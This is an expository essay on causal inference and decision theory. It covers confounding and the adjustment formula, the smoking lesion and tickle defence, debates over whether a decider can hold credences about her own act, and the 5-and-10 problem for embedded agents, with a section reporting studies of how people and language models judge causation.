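The treatment adds ten percentage points to the chance of recovery in each group, yet treated patients recover less often overall than untreated ones, because most of them were severe cases, who do worse with or without treatment. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in the opposite direction, a treatment that looks helpful overall but harms both younger and older patients. When the confounder is the patient's need for the treatment, the problem is usually called "confounding by indication". A test question in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and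 Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a drug that doctors give to the sickest patients when other treatments fail. Patients who get the drug die more often, but this doesn't mean that the drug kills them.

A doctor who relied on the bottom row would behave oddly. Pearl points out that such doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose sex they didn't know. In this hospital, the doctor would treat any patient she knew was severely ill and any patient she knew was mildly ill, but would refuse to treat a patient she hadn't examined.

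### The adjustment formula

The overall recovery rates are averages of the rates for severe and mild patients:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | untreated) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

The weights are the shares of severe and mild cases among the patients who got that option. They differ between the two lines, so comparing 58% with 72% mixes up the effect of the treatment with the effect of being less ill. If the hospital treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severe, and if it treated no one, half of the untreated patients would be. The causal probabilities therefore use equal weights:

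P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

To derive the general formula, let c stand for a value of the confounder, such as "severe", and let Σ mean that we add up the terms for all its values. The ordinary rules of probability still apply after an intervention, so:

P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | do(A), c) · P(c | do(A))

Treating a patient doesn't change how ill she was beforehand, so P(c | do(A)) is just P(c). And if severity is the only thing that connects the doctors' choices with recovery, then among equally ill patients the ones they treated were no different from the ones they didn't. In that case P(O | do(A), c) is the same as P(O | A, c), which we can get from the records. Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

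P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | A, c) · P(c)

The ordinary conditional probability P(O | A) has the same form, but with weights P(c | A) instead of P(c). In the hospital, severe cases are 60 percentage points more common among the treated patients, and severity lowers the chance of recovery by 40 points. Confounding therefore subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 24 points, from the true effect of +10, which gives the −14 in the records.

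The derivation assumes there is no unmeasured confounder. Suppose that, within each severity group, the doctors preferred to treat patients who had family at home to nurse them. If home nursing raised the chance of recovery by 25 points, and was 40 points more common among the treated patients in each group, it would account for the whole ten-point difference and the treatment would have no effect. The table would look the same, and data on a million more patients wouldn't help unless they recorded which patients had someone at home.

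The formula also requires each act to occur sometimes in every group. If the doctors had treated all the severe patients, the hospital would have no evidence for the figure of 40%. An analyst could guess it by assuming that the treatment helps severe patients as much as mild ones, but couldn't confirm the guess from the records.

Adjusting for some recorded variables introduces errors. Another question in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* describes a company that interviews only people with either top grades or startup experience. Among the people it interviews, those with higher grades are less likely to have startup experience, because anyone without top grades needed the experience to get an interview. The two may be unrelated among applicants in general. So we shouldn't adjust for a common *effect* of the things we are comparing, which in this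 example is getting an interview.

We also shouldn't adjust for a consequence of the act. Suppose "severe" in the hospital's records described each patient on the day *after* the doctors decided whether to treat her, and they had decided without regard to her condition. The same table would then mean that the treatment left 80% of patients severely ill, compared with 20% of those who went without it. The bottom row would be the right one to use, and the treatment would be harmful. The numbers are the same in both cases. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain that different causal diagrams can imply the same correlations. We therefore need to know something about what causes what before we adjust the figures.

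### Choosing at random

Now suppose the hospital tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each patient. About half of the patients in each arm will be severe cases, so P(c | A) = P(c), and the adjusted and unadjusted figures are the same. About 70% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated ones recover, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of patients grows. The coin also balances home nursing and every other factor present before the toss, including those nobody has thought of, so a randomised trial doesn't need the adjustment formula. The coin toss stops these factors from influencing who is treated, just as do(A) deletes the arrows into the act in the causal diagram.

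Governments sometimes randomise an act for their own reasons. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economist Joshua Angrist, who used the draft lottery to estimate the effects of military service. Socioeconomic background and other factors normally affect who serves, but the lottery broke that connection.

A trial gives an average for the people in it. In a hospital where only 10% of the patients were severely ill, recovery would be 86% with treatment and 76% without it. The difference is still ten points because the treatment helps both groups equally. If it helped severely ill patients and harmed mildly ill ones, a doctor who knew how ill her patient was would need the figures for that patient's group.

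A decider's own past choices can mislead her too, because what she believed determined what she tried. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler, the Dieter's Dilemma. A woman takes a supplement that suppresses a harmless symptom of a disease but has no effect on the disease itself. She mistakenly believes that the symptom causes the disease. While she seldom takes the supplement, she finds that the symptom and the disease go together, so she concludes that the supplement protects her and takes it more often. Once she takes it all the time, the symptom never appears and the correlation vanishes, so she concludes that the supplement is useless and cuts down. If it is cheap enough, she may settle into taking it some of the time, which produces just enough of a correlation to justify the habit. When Ambuehl and Huang tested this theory in 2025, people's choices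 moved in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted, and their beliefs about the causes didn't fit the theory.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a standard example in decision theory. In it, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene (a brain lesion in some versions) causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Someone who enjoys smoking knows this and is deciding whether to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases medical Newcomb problems, with the gene corresponding to the predictor.

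Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 30% of carriers and 10% of other people get cancer. The gene makes people crave cigarettes, so 90% of carriers have the craving, compared with 10% of others. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. So about 25% of smokers and 15% of non-smokers get cancer. If cancer has a utility of −100 and the pleasure of smoking is worth 5, smoking has an expected utility of about −20 and abstaining about −15. A naive evidentialist therefore abstains. A causalist uses the overall cancer rate of 20% for both acts, which gives −15 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, and therefore smokes. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that functional decision theory also recommends smoking, although it gave the same answer as evidential decision theory about the twin prisoners.

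However, an evidentialist's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in the population. Consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient she hasn't examined. In the hospital's records, treatment is evidence of severe illness because the doctors knew how ill their patients were. This doctor knows that severity played no part in her choice, so her decision to treat is no evidence that her patient is severely ill. Her conditional probabilities are therefore 70% and 60%, the same as the causal ones.

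The *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory applies the same reasoning to what a decider knows about herself. Its name comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational decider always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge works like the tickle.

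Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument step by step. Let T be a full description of the decider's beliefs and desires, G the gene and A the act of smoking. Eells assumed that the gene can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires. Once we know T, then, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

P(A | T and G) = P(A | T and not G)

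Independence works in both directions, so smoking makes no further difference to the probability that she has the gene:

P(G | A and T) = P(G | T)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene, so:

P(cancer | A and T) = P(cancer | T)

In other words, T screens off smoking from cancer. In the example, the craving is the only part of T that matters:

| What she knows | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she does not |
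|---|---|---|
| Only the population figures | 25% | 15% |
| That she has the craving | 28% | 28% |
| That she does not have it | 12% | 12% |

A woman who notices the craving gets bad news before she chooses. Once she has it, smoking has an expected utility of −23 and abstaining −28, so the evidentialist smokes too.

This is the method the hospital used, except that the hospital averaged over its groups, whereas the decider knows which group she is in. Vassend observes that the craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation just as holding the gene fixed would. The decider doesn't need to think of the craving as a confounder, as long as she takes account of everything she knows.

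Eells thought the defence would also lead an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor must foresee your choice from some trait of yours. If that trait influences your choice through beliefs and desires you know you have, taking one box is no further evidence that the million is there. Jeffrey defended a similar idea without assuming a common cause. He held that a decider acts on the beliefs she has at the end of her deliberation, when she already knows nearly everything her act could tell her.

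The defence's comparison works only while the person deciding gives each act some chance, much as the hospital needs both treated and untreated patients in every group. If T includes all her beliefs and desires, and she is certain to do whatever they recommend, then T determines which act she will perform. The probability of cancer given T and the other act is then undefined, so the two acts can't be compared.

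### Objections to the tickle defence

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) cites discussions by Lewis, Paul Horwich and others of gaps and idealizations in the defence. Lewis accepted that a fully rational person who knew her own mind could not face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may not be able to tell how strong her desires are before she acts, or something besides her beliefs and desires may influence her choice.

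Suppose, for example, that the gene also weakens self-control, so that among people with the craving, 90% of carriers smoke but only 40% of non-carriers do. A woman who knows she has the craving then has a 29% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 22% chance if she doesn't, because resisting the craving is evidence that she lacks the gene. The extra seven percentage points of cancer risk outweigh a pleasure worth 5, so the evidentialist again abstains. Weak self-control is an unmeasured confounder among people who have the craving.

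According to Khan, Eells answered that a rational person will think the gene's influence on *how* she decides is negligible compared with that of her training and everything else that made her rational. This is believable for someone calmly working through a decision problem, but less so for someone craving a cigarette, since people often smoke after deciding not to.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that every decision theory is demanding to use. A causalist, for example, has to assign probabilities to complete accounts of what depends on her act. He argues that we should judge the theories by comparing the best version of each. That is a fair way to compare them as ideals, but someone looking at cancer statistics also needs to know whether the figures apply to her, and a defence that assumes perfect self-knowledge can't help her work that out.

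Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail if the predictor knows more about the decider than the decider knows about herself. A brain scan, for example, might reveal things about how she makes decisions that introspection wouldn't. If she believes that the predictor has such a scan, her choice can still be evidence about the box even after she has reviewed all her beliefs and desires. Huttegger says that such a person doesn't see herself as acting "with integrity", because she thinks something other than her beliefs, her desires and her decision rule is influencing her choice. He limits his reconciliation of the two theories to people who do act with integrity. This leaves out many versions of Newcomb's problem, since the predictor's success is easiest to explain if the predictor knows something that the decider doesn't.

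In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) argues that the defence can fail even when it removes the correlation. In his Popcorn Problem, you are at the cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, exactly when there is popcorn to buy. You are so suggestible that you expect to go if and only if the signal influences you. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so according to evidential decision theory, you should go. You notice that you are now inclined to go, take this as further evidence of popcorn, and become more inclined still. By the end, you may be sure both that you will go and that there is popcorn. Your act is then no longer evidence of anything, but your reasoning has led you to make a wasted trip.

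In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever is in the opaque box, so making the act independent of the state is enough to get the right answer. In the popcorn problem, the right choice also depends on *how probable* each state is. The adjustment formula weights each state by its probability before we know the act, whereas the moviegoer ends up weighting it by its probability among people who go. An evidentialist might reply that your inclination came from a calculation, not from the signal, and so is no evidence about popcorn. That would solve the problem if you could be sure of it, but you can't be, because a subliminal signal could have affected you without your noticing.

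### How people and language models answer

Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from their survey of the research that, when people consider what will follow from an act, they broadly understand the difference between a correlation and an effect. In a 2009 experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman, an act was correlated with another factor. Some participants learned that the act caused the factor, and others that the factor caused the act. Both groups drew the same conclusions about the factor if they heard only that someone had performed the act. But if they heard that the person had deliberately chosen the act, or that someone had forced it on her, the group that had learned that the act caused the factor thought the factor more likely than the other group did. Participants therefore treated a deliberate choice as an intervention, as a causalist would.

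People are worse at judging the size of an effect. Ambuehl and Huang found in 2025 that many participants who studied data on yes-or-no variables estimated the effects at only about a quarter of their true size. Rehder found in the same year that the average estimate was about right for variables that could take any value, which carry more information.

People also see effects that aren't in the data. In a typical experiment, 80 of 100 patients recover with a medicine and 16 of 20 recover without it. The rate is 80% either way, but the average participant concludes that the medicine works. Ng and colleagues found in 2026 that participants in a similar experiment had assumed, unprompted, that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. If that were true, the medicine would have helped, just as the treatment did in the hospital. The participants understood how confounding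 works, but they had no evidence for this confounder.

Language models can identify confounding but often don't mention it when someone asks for advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six sets of findings about companies that had adopted AI. Each finding was a correlation with an obvious alternative explanation, such as larger firms being more likely to adopt AI. When asked for an academic assessment, the models named specific problems of this kind in 92–100% of their answers. When asked for management advice on the same findings, they did so in 7–18%. The prompt "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships" then raised the rate to 73–100%.

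The academic prompt also mentioned causal relationships, so the comparison partly measures whether the models follow a hint. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the user asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. A manager who asks how to present a plan is therefore unlikely to hear that the evidence for it may be confounded.

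Familiar names can also influence a model's answer. Du and colleagues gave older models data on how a drink affects health, labelling the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whichever effect the data contained. Models did better across the whole set of tests when they could write and run code to analyse the data. *Caliper* (2026), which tests whether models rely on wording or on causal structure, reports a similar weakness. On questions about the effect of a treatment, five models' average accuracy fell from 72% in one condition to 61% in the other. The drop would make sense if the models had memorised common causal claims.

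Some tests use misleading correlations on purpose. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes one, CausalT5K, in which the correlation suggests the wrong answer in every case. This catches models that mistake correlations for effects, but a model that treated every correlation as misleading might also do well.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead let models run experiments on simulated systems. When the question named the comparison to make, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy on the simpler questions. In a second, much harder task, the models had to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, by finding which of about 25 controls to change with only 15 experiments. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding a working repair in 53% of cases, compared with 51% for a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and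 then tested them.

In some systems, confounding reversed the correlation, so a model had to turn a control the opposite way from what the data suggested. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 38%, about the same as their overall success rates, so misleading correlations were not the main obstacle for either model. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two separate causes each needed a fix. When one of their experiments included a working fix, the models recommended it 95% of the time.

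## Whether a decider can forecast her own act

The ratio that defines a conditional probability, P(O and A) / P(A), includes the probability of the act. The student's classmate could supply this number, because she thought the student was 50% likely to study. But the student is still deciding, and it would be odd for her to say there is an even chance that she will study, as if she were forecasting rain. Philosophers call a person's own probability for something her *credence* in it, and her probability for an act she is still deciding about is an *act credence*. If she can't have act credences, she can't use the ratio to work out how likely she is to pass given that she studies, and Jeffrey's formula for expected utility has no weights.

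### The crowding-out thesis

Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for the view that nobody can decide what to do and forecast what she will do at the same time. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of it. The weak thesis is that someone facing a choice gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Jeffrey and many others have held some form of the weak thesis, which fits the thought that a person who is certain what she will do has nothing left to decide. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn.

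In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) thinks this version of the weak thesis is slightly too strong, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If you tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads would fail to settle at one half is 0, but it is logically possible. On Levi's version, the decider only has to regard each option as a serious possibility.

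Under either thesis, she can still forecast what other people will do. Levi also lets her forecast her own later choices. While the student is deciding whether to study tonight, she can say how likely she is to study next week, but not how likely she is to study tonight.

The strong thesis does extend to anything that the act is evidence about. Suppose the student gives herself a 55% chance of passing overall, a 90% chance if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The rules of probability then fix her credence in studying:

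P(A) = [P(O) − P(O | not A)] / [P(O | A) − P(O | not A)] = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

So if she can't have a credence in studying, she can't have an overall forecast of passing either. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, counts such consequences against the thesis. In his example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't have any credence about whether she will worry. This matters little in practice, since a decider needs the conditional forecast, not the overall one. But it is strange to tell a student that she can have no opinion about how likely she is to pass until she has decided whether to study tonight.

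### Bets on one's own act

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis start from the idea that a credence is a willingness to bet. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a party, and staying at home is worth $3 more to her than going. A friend offers her a bet that costs $6 and pays $10 if she goes. For a bet on the weather, accepting these terms would show a credence of at least 60%. But she can buy this bet and then go to the party, making $4 on the bet and ending up $1 better off than if she had stayed at home without it. So she may accept even if, a moment earlier, she thought she was very unlikely to go.

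| Bet on going | Price as a share of the prize | Profit if she goes | Her best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $6, pays $10 | 0.6 | $4 | Buy it and go |
| Costs $3, pays $5 | 0.6 | $2 | Refuse it and stay at home |
| Costs $16, pays $20 | 0.8 | $4 | Buy it and go |

Whether she accepts a bet depends on the profit, not the odds. She refuses the second bet, though it has the same odds as the first, and accepts the third, though its odds are worse. Spohn concluded in 1977 that no odds would make a bet on her own act fair in her eyes, and so that she has no credence about the act for betting odds to measure.

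Levi considers someone who already prefers to go. She can choose to both buy a bet that she will go and go, and she loses nothing at any price up to the full prize. Her highest price is therefore the whole prize. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will go, and by the weak thesis staying at home is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers some options to others, so there would never be an inferior option for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi would rather give up act credences than those principles.

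Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's argument works only if the woman is sure that she will go once she has bought the bet. If she thinks she might pay the $6 and then stay on the sofa, she has reason to refuse. A defender of the strong thesis can't easily assume that she is sure, because on the weak thesis, people don't have this kind of certainty about their present options. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about Levi's packages with the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he isn't willing just to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. Levi answers that the example addresses a different question. If "buy and go" is a single option under the woman's control, she can't doubt that she will go after choosing it. If it isn't, she is no longer deliberating about whether to go.

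That answer seems right as far as it goes, but the argument still depends on treating credences as betting rates. Hájek shows that this can fail badly even when no one is deliberating. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about the money and his confidence would drop, so the bet would change the credence it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences need not correspond to betting rates. Levi's position in 2007 is similar. He says that his argument was always conditional on equating the two, and that a decider could coherently have act credences of some other kind, though they would be useless to her.

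Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure an act credence without disturbing it. The woman agrees to a price for the $10 bet, and her friend then decides whether she must buy or sell it. She has no idea which he will choose, so the agreement gives her no motive to go or to stay at home. Suppose her credence in going is 60%. At a price of $6, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At $7 she would lose $1 on average by buying, and at $5 she would lose $1 on average by selling. If she is cautious and judges the agreement by whichever of the two is worse for her, she will accept only $6. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because the slightest hint about the friend's choice would give her a motive. But the arrangement shows that an act credence could have some connection with betting, which is enough to answer the charge that the idea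 makes no sense.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz makes the strong thesis so intuitive. A decider picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so she has no use for act credences. The student's calculation supports this. If p is her credence that she will study, her probability of both studying and passing is 0.9p. Her probability of passing given that she studies is then 0.9p / p, which equals 0.9 as long as p isn't zero. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 whether she is nearly certain she will study or thinks it a remote possibility.

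James Joyce, one of the strongest critics of the crowding-out thesis, agrees with this part of it. He says that act probabilities "wash out" of the calculation, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) offers an exception in Bob, who enjoys defying predictions, including his own. It doesn't seem fallacious for Bob to consider what he expected to do. But his expectation matters to him because it changes how much he would enjoy each act, as a friend's expectation might. Most people's utilities don't depend on predictions in this way.

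Causal decision theory, oddly, has more use for act credences than evidential decision theory does. Hájek points out that if your act is correlated with the dependency hypotheses, you need a credence in the act to work out how probable the hypotheses are. In Newcomb's problem, let p be your credence that you will take one box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the probability q that the million is in the opaque box is:

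q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, q is 0.5, and the causal expected utilities are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. If p is 0.9, they are 892,000 and 893,000. Your opinion about what you will do changes both values a great deal, but it doesn't affect the choice, because two boxes are always worth 1,000 more. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that information about what you are likely to do is relevant whenever it bears on what your acts would cause. In some problems it changes which act has the higher expected utility, so the best choice can change as you deliberate.

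Act credences can also be useful before the calculation starts. Rabinowicz suggests that if an option looks unattractive and you think you are unlikely to choose it, you can reasonably spend less time considering it. Even if act credences were useless, people might still have them. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with our wishes about things we can't affect. In Savage's theory, how strongly you prefer one state of the world to another makes no difference to your choice, but you can still have the preference.

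### Freedom and evidence about oneself

Many people find the strong thesis attractive because forecasting your own choice seems to treat it as something that will happen to you. Hájek replies that friends can forecast what you will do without denying that you are free, often by imagining themselves in your position. You can likewise forecast your own choice next Tuesday. He sees no reason why a forecast would conflict with freedom only when it is about your own present choice.

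Huw Price made this idea more exact in a 1993 paper, where he wrote that, from the decider's point of view, free acts are "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". He was developing Frank Ramsey's remark that a present choice can be a sign of the past to other people, or to the same person later, but not to the person making it. If Price is right, a woman who freely decides to smoke gets no evidence from her decision that she carries the gene for cancer. Evidential decision theory then permits her to smoke, as in the tickle defence, but on Price's argument she need not have noticed a craving first.

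Price later added that the decider has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek thinks this is false, because she knows what she chose in similar situations and what people like her tend to choose. She may also notice that she is leaning slightly towards, say, the red wine, which nobody else can detect. So she typically has more evidence about her choice than an onlooker has, and Hájek finds it strange to allow the onlooker a credence about that choice while denying her one.

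Joyce takes a position between these, accepting that the decider has evidence about her act but arguing that she may ignore it, because her beliefs about what she will decide can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the student has skipped studying on nine of the last ten evenings. If she becomes convinced that she will decide to study, and she is right that the decision is hers to make, her conviction is excellent evidence that she will study. The same holds if she becomes convinced that she won't. On Joyce's model, her confidence that she will decide to study rises as she finds more reasons to study, and she has decided once she is certain of it. He uses the name *evidential autonomy thesis* for the claim that a free decider need not fit her beliefs about her own act to her earlier evidence.

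This doesn't remove the conflict in Newcomb's problem. Your decision would override whatever the predictor's record suggests about you, but it can't change what the predictor has already put in the box. Jeffrey had come to suspect that people in Newcomb's problem could not see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, answers that they can, because they can create evidence about their acts that outweighs any earlier correlation, and so the problem remains a real counterexample to evidential decision theory.

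It is less clear how far autonomy extends when an act is hard to carry out. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses Berislav Marušić's example of a woman who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. In a second version, she always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases, but Vavova argues that the woman herself should treat them differently because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she regards giving up as something that might just happen to her, she makes a mistake that may cause her to fail. Vavova doesn't conclude that the woman should ignore her record. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, can arrange for help or avoid trying in a stressful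 month.

Joyce limits autonomy to acts that depend only on the decision the person is making now. The woman can decide tonight to sign up and to go for a run tomorrow. Whether she trains in the fourth month depends on decisions she hasn't made yet, and the 30% is ordinary evidence about those decisions. So when she compares her options, it would be safer to list "sign up" as the act and "finish the training" as one of its uncertain outcomes. If she lists "run the marathon" as the act, she is assuming that she will succeed.

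### Two meanings of "credence"

Hájek also objects that the strong thesis leaves strange gaps in a person's beliefs. In the morning you may think it 50% likely that you will order red wine tonight. The thesis implies that you lose this credence when you start to deliberate at seven o'clock, although you haven't learned anything, and that you have a credence again once you have ordered.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common whenever people take time to think. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, and she has no new figure yet. A person who is deliberating may be in much the same position regarding her own act. The example shows that the gaps are harmless, but not that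 they are unavoidable, since one could also say that Marple keeps her 75% until she replaces it.

Liu and Price regard much of the dispute as verbal. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) they trace the strong thesis to Ramsey, who defined a degree of belief by the gambles a person would accept. On that definition, nothing could count as an act credence, because a bet on your own act only adds to what the act pays, as it did for the woman and the party. Joyce uses "belief" more widely. He thinks an intention is partly a belief about what you will do, so a half-formed intention to study comes with a credence in studying. Ramsey would have accepted that you can have a half-formed intention, but would not have called it a belief. Liu and Price even allow that you could carry a phone that estimates your probability of studying from your past behaviour. You and the phone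 together would then have an act credence, if we chose to count the two of you as one agent.

Liu and Price do think one point of substance remains. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you *expect* to order it. You answer the second question by deciding whether to have toast, so you can't treat it as a separate inquiry into your habits. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this feature transparency. Liu and Price argue that it explains both what is right in the strong thesis and why Joyce's evidential autonomy holds.

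Their diagnosis fits Levi and Joyce well, since both deny that a decider should use her track record to settle what she will do now. It fits Hájek less well, because he thinks she may have an ordinary credence about her act, based on ordinary evidence. On any of these views, the student can keep her 90% and 20%. If she has a credence about her act, it cancels out. If she doesn't, she can follow Ramsey, who thought it "evidently possible" to have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having a definite degree of belief in the other.

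### Acts thought impossible

p no longer cancels when it is zero. The ratio becomes 0/0, and the rule P(O and A) = P(O | A) · P(A) becomes 0 = P(O | A) · 0, which any value of P(O | A) satisfies. Someone who is certain that she won't do something can therefore believe anything about what would follow if she did, without breaking the rule. If she wrongly expects a bad enough outcome, she has a reason not to act, and then she never finds out that she was wrong.

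*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, studies this difficulty in agents that are part of the world they reason about and can examine their own workings. In their "5-and-10" problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible, so it should take the $10. But suppose it is sure that it will take the $5 and believes that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Given those beliefs, its best choice is the $5. It then gets $5, as it expected, and nothing it experiences contradicts its belief about the $10.

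Demski and Garrabrant show that a program can arrive at such a belief by valid logic. The program is given its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay it the value of the bill it takes. Before choosing, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

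The proof uses the logician's "if", where "if A, then C" counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program will find it and, since $5 is more than nothing, will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
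3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system which can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Every statement in this argument is true, including P. The program goes wrong by using the logician's "if" to compare its options. Causal decision theorists would say that it should have calculated what it *would* get if it took the $10, which is plainly $10. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this is plain to us because we are looking from outside. We described the agent's surroundings as a rule that turns its act into a payment. An agent inside the problem can't observe that rule. It has to work out what depends on what, and part of the evidence would have to come from an act that it never performs.

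The problem also arises for agents that use probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent whose probabilities are the prices in a simulated market where traders bet on what will happen. One rich trader buys and sells called-off bets until the prices imply the right payoff for taking the $5 and far too low a payoff for taking the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and the market refunds its bets about the $10, which the agent didn't take.

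People don't seem to have this trouble with banknotes. When asked what would happen if you took the $5, you might say that you would have to be blind to do that. This is an odd belief about an act you are sure to avoid, but it does no harm because you still take the $10. The agent is more like a student who is certain that she will never study and that studying is useless. Because she never studies, she would never find out if she was wrong about its being useless.

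### Keeping every act possible

The simplest repair is to never give a possible act zero probability. Many philosophers have defended this as a general rule about credences, called regularity. An agent might seem to satisfy it easily, since even a program that knows its own code can't be certain that its hardware will work. The ratio is then always defined, but its value may still not be sensible.

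Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would probably do many other harmful things. Suppose it puts the probability of going right at one in a thousand, all of it from such damage. The probability of disaster given that it goes right is then well defined and very high. It may even be accurate, since disaster does follow nearly every time the agent goes right. But if this is the agent's only reason for always going left, it has made a mistake. In the terms of the hospital example, the damage is a confounder. The causal probability P(disaster | do(go right)) leaves it out, but the agent can't estimate that probability from its own history, which contains no case of a healthy agent going right.

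### Taking conditional probability as basic

Another repair is to stop defining conditional credence as a ratio, as Jeffrey did and Hájek has long urged. Rabinowicz sketches how this could work for someone with no act credences. Her beliefs may have gaps, as long as the gaps could be filled so that the ratio rule holds wherever the act has a probability above zero. The student's 90% and 20% pass this test, because they fit any credence in studying between 0 and 1.

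Treating conditional probability as basic fully answers the strong thesis, because evidential decision theory can then do without act credences. But it doesn't help the agent in the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, the ratio rule puts no limit on what it may believe about the $10. It can consistently hold, as a basic judgment, that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. The approach allows the right answer without requiring it, so the agent still needs a reason to prefer the sensible judgment, such as knowledge of how banknotes work or experience of taking the $10.

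### Acting at random

An agent can get that experience by sometimes acting at random. Programmers call this *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter that stands for the small chance of a random act. An agent that picks a bill at random 2% of the time will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. In the simulated market, the misleading trader's bets about the $10 now go ahead, so the trader loses money and influence. *Two Major Obstacles* reports that the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time.

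The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat the results as a special case with no bearing on its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that an agent should do something else if it becomes too sure what it will do. Exploring is also risky, since an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes pick a disastrous option just to see what happens.

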